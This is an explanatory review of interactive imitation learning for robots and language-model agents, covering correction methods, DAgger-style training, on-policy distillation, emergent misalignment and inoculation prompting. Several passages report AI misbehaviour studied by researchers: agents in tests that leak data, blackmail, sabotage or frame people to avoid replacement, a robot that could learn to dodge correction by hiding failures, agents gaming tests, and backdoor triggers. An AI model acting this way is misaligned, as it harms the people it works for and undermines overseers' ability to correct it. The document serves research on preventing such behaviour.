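Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For assembling cardboard boxes, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them, and completions per hour had doubled after both rounds.

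These results don't show how much the corrections contributed. In two other experiments, the researchers used no corrections. In one, two rounds of practice at folding T-shirts and shorts raised the success rate above 90% and completions per hour by 50%. In the other, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it met a strict standard in 97% of trials, which required the collar to face up. Judgments of success and failure were therefore enough to remove a specific error.

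Amin and colleagues also say, without measuring it, that takeovers are disruptive, vary in quality even among experts, and don't improve subtle qualities such as speed. If they are right, marking every correction as good will sometimes reinforce a clumsy one.

### Reading a push as evidence

Unlike these methods, the one in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) is designed to infer why the person intervened. It is for a robot arm that plans its own path. When someone pushes such an arm, it usually gives way and then returns to its old plan. In this method, the push also changes the reward function behind the plan.

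The reward of a path ξ is θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ lists features of the path, such as how close it stays to the table, and θ gives each feature a weight. The robot knows the features but not the right weights. A push changes the weights as follows:

1. The robot plans ξ_r, the best path under its current weights.
2. When a person pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and keeps its endpoints fixed. The result, ξ_h, is an estimate of the path the person wanted.
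3. The software looks for new weights θ′ that make the bent path score as far above the planned one as possible, with a penalty for moving far from the current weights. It maximizes θ′ · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2α), where α sets the size of the update. Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ′ = θ + α[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

4. The robot replans with the new weights.

Ten people tested this on a real arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high or over a laptop. When the arm learned from their pushes, they used significantly less force and spent less time correcting it than when it returned to its old plan after each push. They rated the learning arm's understanding of the task at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other version, but did not find it more predictable.

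### A push that teaches two things

The update assumes that the person intended every change their push made to the path. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup past a laptop. It already gives some weight to keeping away from the laptop, but none to keeping the cup low. A person pushes the arm down, and their hand also drags it slightly toward the laptop. Both features run from 0 to 1, and α is 1.

| | Closeness to table | Distance from laptop |
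|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Path after the push | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight before the push | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight after the push | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The robot has learned to carry the cup lower, but it also gives less weight to keeping the cup away from the laptop. Suppose that a detour around the laptop raises the distance feature by 0.5 and that the extra path length carries a penalty of 0.2. Before the push, the detour was worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, more than the penalty, so the robot took it. Now the detour is worth only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the robot carries the cup over the laptop.

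Because the robot plans, this is a wrong goal in the strict sense and not just a misplaced habit.

Losey and colleagues' remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, closeness to the table changed by 0.4 and distance from the laptop by 0.2, so the weights become 0.4 for the table and 0.5 for the laptop, and the robot keeps taking the detour.

They tested this with a simulated person who tended to pull the cup toward their own body while lowering it. When the robot updated every feature, the person had to correct it during 5.24 timesteps on average, partly to undo what earlier pushes had taught it. When it updated one feature at a time, the average fell to 3.56.

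A study with 12 people gave mixed results. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights closer to the right ones than updating all features at once. When only the height was wrong, updating one at a time protected the angle better but corrected the height less well. Participants felt they had to undo fewer mistakes with this method, but they did not push the arm any less.

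The rule can also choose the wrong feature. If the push had lowered the cup by only 0.1 and moved it 0.3 closer to the laptop, the robot would have learned nothing about height and reduced the weight it gave to the laptop to 0.2. A similar error may explain the poorer result for height, though the study did not test this.

### Pushes that no feature explains

Sometimes the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. Suppose someone keeps pushing the arm away from a vase, and each push happens to move the cup 0.05 further from the laptop. Ten pushes would raise the laptop's weight by 0.5, although the person never thought about the laptop.

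Bobu and colleagues designed their safeguard of estimating β for physical corrections as well as demonstrations. A hard push that barely changes any known feature is a poor way to pursue any goal the robot can represent. Such a push suggests a low β, so the robot has reason to leave the weights mostly unchanged.

The safeguard would give no warning if the vase stood right beside the laptop, because every push away from the vase would also be an efficient way to avoid the laptop. Demonstrations that fit two goals equally well pose the same problem.

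### When people choose to step in

Every method so far depends on people intervening at the right moments. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. Sixty people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put colored shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm if it was heading for the wrong place. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half.

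| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and are more forgiving of a weak one. Fatigue may also have contributed, since the weak robot needed three times as many corrections.

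People also corrected the weak robot later. When the arm took the ordinary efficient path, the weak robot had less than 5% of its path left when people corrected it, compared with about 14% for the competent robot. How hard people pushed was only weakly related to how precise their corrections were, which is a problem for methods that treat a stronger push as a request for a larger change.

The study measured people's behavior but not its effect on learning. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed paths. If the pattern holds during real training, the meaning of a correction will change as the robot improves. Early on, people may withhold corrections because they have stopped expecting much, and later they may correct the robot only because they have become strict.

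The effect of a missed correction depends on the training method. HG-DAgger would lose some data, because it trains only on what people do while they are in control. A method that treats the lack of a correction as approval would teach the robot that the mistake was acceptable.

### Penalizing what leads to a correction

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a person's decision to intervene as the only source of reward. The robot's action just before a takeover earns −1, and every other action earns 0. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the robot to avoid takeovers. The idea is that people can often recognize a mistake even when they can't correct it well. A driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision gives a poor demonstration of driving, but the timing of the braking shows that something had already gone wrong.

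They tested this with simulated teachers of varying skill. These are the results for a two-legged walking robot, with scores on a scale where a good reference policy gets 100:

| Teacher's own score | About 110 | About 70 | About 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF, well-timed takeovers | 109 | 100 | 103 |
| RLIF, takeovers at random | 107 | 76 | 19 |
| HG-DAgger | 54 | 45 | 12 |
| HG-DAgger, 85% random takeovers | 113 | 70 | 20 |

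When the teacher took control at random and had it most of the time, the policy that copied it did only about as well as the teacher. RLIF did far better than a poor teacher, but only when the takeovers were well timed. The simulation timed them with a separate judge that could recognize bad actions even when the teacher couldn't perform good ones, so most of the information about the task came from the judge. In a further test, the policy was worse when the judge was less accurate.

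The method worked with real people too. A robot arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm and succeeded in every test after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

Because this reward measures whether anyone intervened, a robot could score well without doing its task. An arm that waits beside the shelf may give the person nothing obvious to correct, and a robot that breaks things out of sight would also avoid the penalty. Luo and colleagues prove that their method does at least as well as DAgger, but they assume that people are more likely to take over when the robot's actions are worse. In their simulation of a robotic hand turning a pen, takeovers became rarer as success increased. They report no robot that avoided takeovers by neglecting its task, so this danger remains theoretical, whereas the harm from badly timed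 takeovers has been measured.

Wang and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how strong the incentive might be. People interrupted the competent robot in 9.8% of the attempts that would have succeeded and 97.2% of those that would have failed. With a penalty of 1 per interruption, the average penalty would be about 0.10 for doing the task and 0.97 for failing, so on average the robot would score better by doing the task. But reinforcement learning favors whatever behavior people interrupt least. If people noticed one kind of failure less than 9.8% of the time, that failure would score better than doing the task properly.

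Amin and colleagues avoid this incentive by basing the reward on whether the attempt succeeded. Their robot can still earn reward for results that only look right to the people judging them. A developer using RLIF could ask a second person to inspect the finished work without telling them when the supervisor had stepped in. If takeovers became rarer but the inspector found just as many failures, the robot would be learning to avoid correction.

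## DAgger-style training for language-model agents

The human teacher is the main limitation of most interactive methods for teaching robots, but a language-model agent can learn from a stronger language model instead. The stronger model can process the agent's work at any point and generate the action it would take next, and it can do this thousands of times.

Take an agent that fixes bugs in software. It receives a bug report and then works in turns. In each turn it writes some reasoning and a command, such as opening a file or running a test, and the computer returns the result. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the situation at turn t as

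sₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where x is the task, each a is one of the agent's turns and each o is what the computer returned. The parts of the robot setting then have direct counterparts:

| | Robot arm | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Camera images, joint positions | The whole transcript so far |
| Action | A short movement | The next message or tool call |
| Teacher | Usually a person | Usually a stronger model |
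| Behavior cloning | Copying recorded movements | Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's transcripts |
| A slight drift | A gripper a centimeter off | Opening the wrong file |

The weakness of cloning also carries over from robots to language-model agents. An agent will eventually open the wrong file, and the teacher's transcripts may contain no example of giving up on that file and looking elsewhere.

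Some of the theory looks more favorable for text than for robots. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty, and their proof might apply to language models because tokens are discrete and fine-tuning uses the log loss. But the proof requires the learner to be able to represent the teacher's policy, which is doubtful when a model with 4 billion parameters copies one with 30 billion.

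Agents can recover from some mistakes much more easily than others. An agent can undo a bad edit in one turn, but it can't undo a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that even restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can make things worse, because the restored agent may repeat the payment.

### Mistakes that stay in the transcript

When a robot arm misses a cup and backs away, its next camera image looks much like any other image of a cup. But a software agent's mistake stays in the transcript, which is part of the model's input on every later turn. Language models learn from their training text to continue in the same style as what came before, so a transcript full of errors may lead to more errors.

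In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total.

If a model got each step right with a constant probability p and never corrected itself, its chance of a flawless run would fall to one half after H steps, where

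H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. A small gain in accuracy per step therefore allows much longer tasks. But p did not stay constant. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was nearly perfect on the first turn, yet its chance of a flawless run fell below one half within 15 turns, and the accuracy of individual turns declined along the way.

A model might become less accurate over a long transcript because of the length alone or because the transcript contains its earlier mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but wrong answers in the history lowered their accuracy too.

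Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may also have shifted these models away from plausible continuations of the text and toward success at the task. Telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, because the checking took up space in the transcript and introduced new arithmetic errors.

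Hiding old turns also helped, which makes sense because the model only needed to remember a running total. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same for agents that write test programs for computer chips. A 30-billion-parameter model succeeded on 63.9% of designs when it saw only its latest program and the resulting feedback, compared with 59.5% when it saw its whole history. Hiding the history made almost no difference for a 4-billion-parameter model. A bug-fixing agent can't discard so much, because its earlier turns contain what it has found out about the code.

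Evidence from more realistic tasks is less clear-cut. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled this pattern of errors leading to more errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites 1,794 annotated coding transcripts in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that when online research agents failed, their first errors clustered near the beginning and the end of the run.

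However, agents often succeed despite making errors. The same study found errors in 36.9% of successful runs. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Agents may be using the earlier recovery in the transcript as an example, although some types of error may simply be easier to fix. Either way, the worst-case assumption behind the quadratic bound, that one mistake ruins everything after it, is too pessimistic for these agents.

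### When an agent mistakes its guess for evidence

An agent's own turns can mislead it even if they contain no error. Suppose the demonstrations come from programmers who already know where the bug is. The first file they open is almost always the right one, and a cloned agent learns to expect this. When the agent works alone, it has to guess which file to open, and it will then be too confident that the bug is there.

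*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The teacher knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the teacher's choices and their results learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

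Feedback doesn't necessarily correct the belief. Their second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher knows which is best, but plays it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A learner that copies this teacher starts with a probability of 20% for each machine. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing.

- If the learner treats its own choice as if the teacher had made it, the choice multiplies the odds of machine 3 being the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6.
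- Winning nothing multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3.
- Together these double the odds, from 1:4 to 2:4, so the probability *rises* from 20% to 33%.

Only the second step is valid, because the learner knew nothing when it chose. The correct odds are 1:12, a probability of about 8%. In one of three simulated runs, the mistaken learner played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds but won only five times. In another it also settled on a bad machine, and in the third it happened to find the best one. Learners that did not count their own choices as evidence were mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run.

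As with the brake light, cloning confuses observing a cue with setting it. Here the cues are the learner's own past actions.

Training on teacher labels for the learner's own transcripts fixes this. The learner plays a machine, its choice goes into the transcript, and the teacher then says which machine it would play next. The teacher's answer is used only as a training label and never enters the transcript. Since the learner chose blindly, machine 3 is the best in only 1 in 13 of the runs where the learner played it and won nothing. The labels reflect this, so a model that fits them perfectly will play machine 3 again 14% of the time, compared with 27% for a model that fits the teacher's own runs.

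The procedure is essentially DAgger's, but Ortega and colleagues point out that it is needed for a different reason. If a learner could match its teacher exactly, DAgger would have little left to correct, but the bias from the teacher's hidden knowledge would remain, however large the network and however many recordings it trained on. Recordings alone can't remove this bias without further assumptions, because they don't show what the same teacher would have done after the learner's choice.

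The bias is small when the agent's observations reveal the information the teacher used, for instance when an error message includes the name of the faulty file. It may also be smaller when the teacher is a model that reads the same transcript as the learner. But if that teacher recognizes a bug from its knowledge of a software library, it still has information the learner lacks.

### Letting the teacher finish the job

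Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, collected data in situations the learner had reached by handing its unfinished work to a teacher:

1. The learner works on a bug until a turn chosen at random between 0 and 30.
2. The teacher takes over and finishes the job. Nothing tells it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
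3. The researchers keep the run only if the repaired code passes all its unit tests, which are small programs that check the code's behavior.
4. They discard runs with three identical commands in a row, or with 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.
5. The learner trains on the teacher's turns. Its own turns remain in the transcript as context but don't serve as labels.

In one run, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The teacher then found it, repaired it and tested the repair.

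In DAgger, the teacher gives one action per situation, and a single action rarely shows whether the job will succeed. Letting the teacher finish the job makes the correction testable. However, Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's guarantee then no longer holds, because the later situations in each run depend partly on the teacher's actions.

Their larger learner had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 transcripts from its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The benchmark is no longer a good test of leading models, so its scores are useful here only for comparing training methods.

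| Additional training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 runs by the teacher alone | 36.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 961 by the teacher alone | 39.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 2,000 by the teacher alone | 40.0% |

Takeover runs therefore helped more than the same number of extra demonstrations, and a mixture of the two worked best. A 7-billion-parameter learner also gained more from takeover runs than from ordinary demonstrations. The absolute scores depend on the setup, since a rival model with a published score of 40.2% scored 36.4% when the researchers tested it themselves.

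The details of the training setup mattered as much as the takeovers. When the larger learner also trained on its own turns, it solved only 31.8%, losing nearly all the gain. Without the filter for repetitive runs, the larger learner solved 36.4%, and the smaller one did worse than before training. The repetitive runs had passed every unit test, so the learner was picking up a useless habit from successful work, much as a robot arm can learn its teacher's pauses.

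The timing of the takeover seemed to matter less. With smaller datasets, takeovers in turns 0 to 6 led to a score of 31.0% and takeovers in turns 16 to 30 led to 32.6%, a difference of eight tasks. Neither score is much above the learner's starting point.

The researchers also measured how far cloned agents stray from their teacher. They ran each model 50 times on each of ten tasks, converted every transcript into a list of numbers representing its content, and compared the learner's distribution with the teacher's at each turn. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Supervised fine-tuning on this teacher's transcripts had therefore not prevented covariate shift in the learners.

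### Grading the learner's own words

A teacher can also grade what the learner writes, without writing anything itself. This is called on-policy distillation, and "distillation" means training a smaller model to copy a larger one. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as imitation learning with an interactive teacher and credits DAgger's line of work. The learner writes an answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the learner's probabilities toward them. On summarization, translation and arithmetic, small models improved about twice as much as with earlier distillation methods.

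Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) popularized a simple version. The AI company scores each token that the learner wrote by

log π_teacher(token) − log π_learner(token)

and uses reinforcement learning to raise the score. On average, the negative of this score is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the learner's behavior is from the teacher's in the situations the learner reaches.

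Suppose the learner is opening a file and writes "utils.py", to which it gives a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.05. The score is ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3, so training makes that choice less likely. If the learner instead writes "parser.py", to which it gives a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives 0.6, the score is ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 1.8, so training makes that choice more likely.

In this version, the teacher can grade only what the learner tries. If the learner gives the right choice, "parser.py", a probability of 1 in 10,000, the teacher will almost never get to grade it, whereas DAgger would put it in the training data at once. For this reason Thinking Machines Lab generally begins with ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues add that the method needs the teacher's probabilities, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Gemini as teachers.

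The main advantage of on-policy distillation is that it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. The teacher only has to read the learner's text to score every token, while reinforcement learning typically gives one score per attempt. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of the Qwen3 models, who started with a learner that scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

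The teacher can be an earlier version of the learner. Fine-tuning a model on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model brought instruction-following back to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge. This result is closer to alignment than the bug-fixing results, because it restored a way of behaving and not just a skill.

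By 2026 the method was in wide use. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls it a core technique for the later stages of training. The paper also finds that the method can fail when teacher and learner have incompatible styles of thinking, or when the teacher has nothing new to teach. In July 2026, LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* announced that the training software Miles could run the method alone or with reinforcement learning.

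### Mixing learner and teacher turn by turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, they choose at random whether the teacher or the learner acts, and they label every turn with what the teacher would do. They run five rounds of 512 tasks each. After each round, the learner trains only on that round's labels, excluding those from runs that ended without a valid submission, whereas the original DAgger trains on the data from all rounds so far.

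They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. They also tried a variant modeled on AggreVaTe, in which the learner works alone for up to 40 turns and the teacher then finishes the task, as in Lauffer's study. They tested the models on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that ran on their system.

| Tasks solved | 4B model | 8B model |
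|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Teacher finishes the run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing beat on-policy distillation by about 18 tasks with the smaller model and 17 with the larger. If each task counts as an independent trial, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so either lead could be due to chance. The fact that both models show a lead is more convincing than either result alone. Turn-by-turn mixing's 6.4-point lead over supervised fine-tuning with the 8B model is less likely to be due to chance.

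Fine-tuning used only the 684 teacher runs that passed their tests, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But when the methods had equal amounts of training data, the 4B model eventually solved 26% of a 100-task subset with mixing and 19% with fine-tuning. On-policy distillation started slowly, reaching 13% after about 3,000 training samples, compared with 20% for mixing. The reinforcement-learning result is weak evidence about that method in general, because the researchers used a separate set of only 293 tasks for training.

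To check whether mixing had reduced covariate shift, Li and colleagues let the 4B model work alone on 100 tasks and measured its reverse KL divergence from the teacher in the situations it reached. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, so the later training on the teacher's transcripts made the model less like its teacher in those situations. With either form of mixing, the divergence fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. With on-policy distillation, it was still near 0.126 after 3,000 samples.

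The teacher controlled most turns throughout this training. Its share β started at 1, fell to 0.8 and then stayed at 0.6, so the learner had at most a 0.4⁵ chance, or about 1%, of controlling any given five turns in a row. The data therefore contain isolated mistakes but few long stretches of the learner's own work. The variant with long stretches did slightly worse, perhaps because a weak learner working alone often gets into situations that teach it little.

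A language model classified the failed runs. Among submitted repairs that did not work, syntax or runtime errors accounted for 15.9% after mixing, compared with 20.3% after supervised fine-tuning, and incorrect solutions made up a larger share. As with the robots that had better memory, training seems to have removed the cruder failures first.

Zhang and colleagues provide further evidence from chip testing, where a simulator measures how much of a chip's design a test program exercises. They had the learner write several drafts, picked mainly the worst, and asked the teacher to revise them. They kept a revision only if the simulator showed enough improvement. With the same number of simulator runs and training examples, having the teacher revise the learner's drafts worked better than having it revise its own. With the full method, a 4B model succeeded on 60.2% of designs after training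 on the teacher's work, 67.0% after training on the teacher's revisions of its drafts, and 69.2% after also training on its own best revisions. The teacher succeeded on 63.9%. The simulator gave the learner a standard that didn't depend on the teacher, which it could hardly have overtaken by copying alone.

### Agreement with the teacher and the teacher's goal

A learner's mistakes can distort a language-model teacher's feedback, because the teacher processes them as part of the text it has to continue. A driving instructor, by contrast, still knows how to drive when the learner drifts toward the edge of the road. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a learner had to work out how many ice cubes remained in a hot frying pan, and it treated the problem as pure arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher penalized the words that began this line of reasoning but not the wrong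 final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the preceding text.

Labels on a flawed transcript can therefore reproduce its flaws. In Lauffer's study, the teacher might treat the learner's guesses as its own considered choices. Ortega and colleagues' remedy works because their teacher can identify the best machine regardless of what the learner has done. None of these studies measured how often a language-model teacher repeats the learner's errors.

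They measured task success and closeness to the teacher, neither of which reveals an agent's goal. Suppose one agent tries to repair the software and another tries to make the tests pass. On most tasks they would write the same commands, get the same score and agree equally well with a teacher that had either goal. Telling them apart would require a task where the goals conflict, such as one where the agent can edit the tests. DAgger-style training would produce such a case only if the learner happened to reach it, and the label would then show what the teacher wants, which may not be what the developer wants.

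The simulator has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left bug detection out of their study and rewarded only coverage, so a test program that exercised every part of a chip without checking any of the results would have received the full reward.

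## Language models that learn more than they were shown

Developers usually test a bug-fixing agent by giving it more bugs to fix. Training on code can cause large changes in how a model behaves on other tasks, and this test would not detect them.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered that language models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. They fine-tuned the models on conversations in which a user asked for ordinary code and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also became more likely to promote anti-human views. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

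When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed, so the flaws alone don't explain the misalignment.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found the effect even with harmless data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which did not happen when the training answers expressed popular tastes. Training on insecure code had a stronger effect than training on unusual tastes.

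*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports the effect across model families, sizes and training methods. Even a rank-1 adapter can produce it. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers, so it can adjust a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million. The measured rates are less dependable, because they shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and some of the apparent misalignment may be a general loss of ability.

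### Three characters that could have written the code

A hypothetical example shows how a model can learn the broad lesson rather than the narrow one. Suppose a model learned three kinds of character from its earlier training on text, and fine-tuning works like updating the probability of each.

| Character | Probability before fine-tuning | Chance of writing insecure code when asked for ordinary code |
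|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98.9% | 10% |
| Helpful, but plants flaws in code | 0.1% | 90% |
| Malicious in general | 1% | 90% |

After ten insecure answers, the helpful character is practically ruled out. The malicious character has a probability of about 91%, and the one that only plants flaws has about 9%. These two predict the code equally well, so the ratio between them is still 10 to 1, as it was before fine-tuning, and more insecure code would not change it.

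If the user asks for flawed code to teach a security course, even a helpful character will write it. All three characters then predict the answers about equally well, so the probability of the helpful one stays at 98.9%. Suppose instead that half of the examples contain bad medical advice. The character that only plants flaws in code would have given good advice, so the malicious one becomes even more probable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* similarly found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increases broad misalignment.

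Fine-tuning doesn't actually calculate these probabilities, but other evidence is consistent with this explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. They could also use a model's internal activity on a set of questions before fine-tuning to partly predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward.

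### Removing a persona from the network

The persona-subspace study went further and intervened inside the network. It identified a few directions in a model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common, and that were present before any fine-tuning. If the columns of a matrix V are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, then

h′ = h − VVᵀh

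removes them from the activity h and leaves the rest unchanged.

Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment, which rose to 45.4% as the researchers added more. Together, these results are strong evidence that the directions cause misalignment. Removing the same directions from the weight updates reduced the rate only to 26.6%, and editing the weights after training did not remove the disposition.

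*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared the attention heads of separately fine-tuned models, which are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. It ranked each model's heads by their connection with misalignment, and three of the top five were the same in every model. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training data has such broad effects.

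### Explaining away the bad behavior

If the apparent reason for a demonstration matters, developers can try to change it. Tan and colleagues did this with inoculation prompting:

1. Take training examples that show a wanted trait and an unwanted one.
2. Before each example, add a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, asking for the unwanted trait.
3. Fine-tune as usual.
4. Remove the instruction when people use the model.

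In a simple test, researchers rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers also used Spanish and capitals when it answered other questions. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

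They then applied the method to emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tasks or unusual tastes. The models still learned each narrow behavior. The instruction plays the same part as the security course in the invented example, because even a normally helpful character might write bad code when told to be malicious.

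The meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction that described subtle errors in code worked, but a very similar one that mentioned only that users often ask for code did not. The researchers think a suitable instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training on them does less to change the model's behavior in general.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a simple model of this:

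change in a trait ≈ k × (level that training favors − level that the instruction already produces)

The constant k measures how much of what the model learns with the instruction carries over to conversations without it. Suppose training favors answers that score 8 out of 10 for brevity and the model normally scores 3, a gap of 5 points. If an instruction to be brief raises the model's score to 7, only 1 point is left to learn. If the instruction raises the score to 9, the gap is negative and training should make the model less brief, which happened in some cases. When training favored playful and brief answers, inoculating against brevity with such an instruction kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity.

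A developer needs to know at least roughly what to inoculate against. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure examples with a secret trigger in the user's message and 6,000 secure ones without it, and the model learned to misbehave only when it saw the trigger. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" prevented most of this misbehavior without identifying the trigger. A general instruction to be evil was much less effective.

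Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers in rare cases, and some system prompts about writing code brought the broad misalignment back. This suggests that the training had tied the misalignment to a context, much as training can tie a robot's movement to a background color.

### Demonstrations that include reasons

Developers can also state the reason they want the model to learn. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show why this might help in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of a language model on documents that explained a set of preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, while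 the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the demonstrations were identical, the difference came from the explanations.

The researchers then applied this to tests in which an agent working for a company finds out that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking company data. They first trained models on documents explaining why self-preservation can distort judgment, then on ordinary conversations that followed the same principles. These are the average rates of harmful behavior:

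| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

For Qwen3-32B, reasoning alone caught up when training included many more conversations, so the documents may matter most when demonstrations are scarce. Explanations also made models less likely to reinterpret a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time when trained on bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations of the values behind them.

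*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, reports a similar difference in a larger model, the company's Claude Sonnet 4. In tests, the model had opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it took them 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 demonstrations in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations lowered this rate only to 15%. When the demonstrations also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

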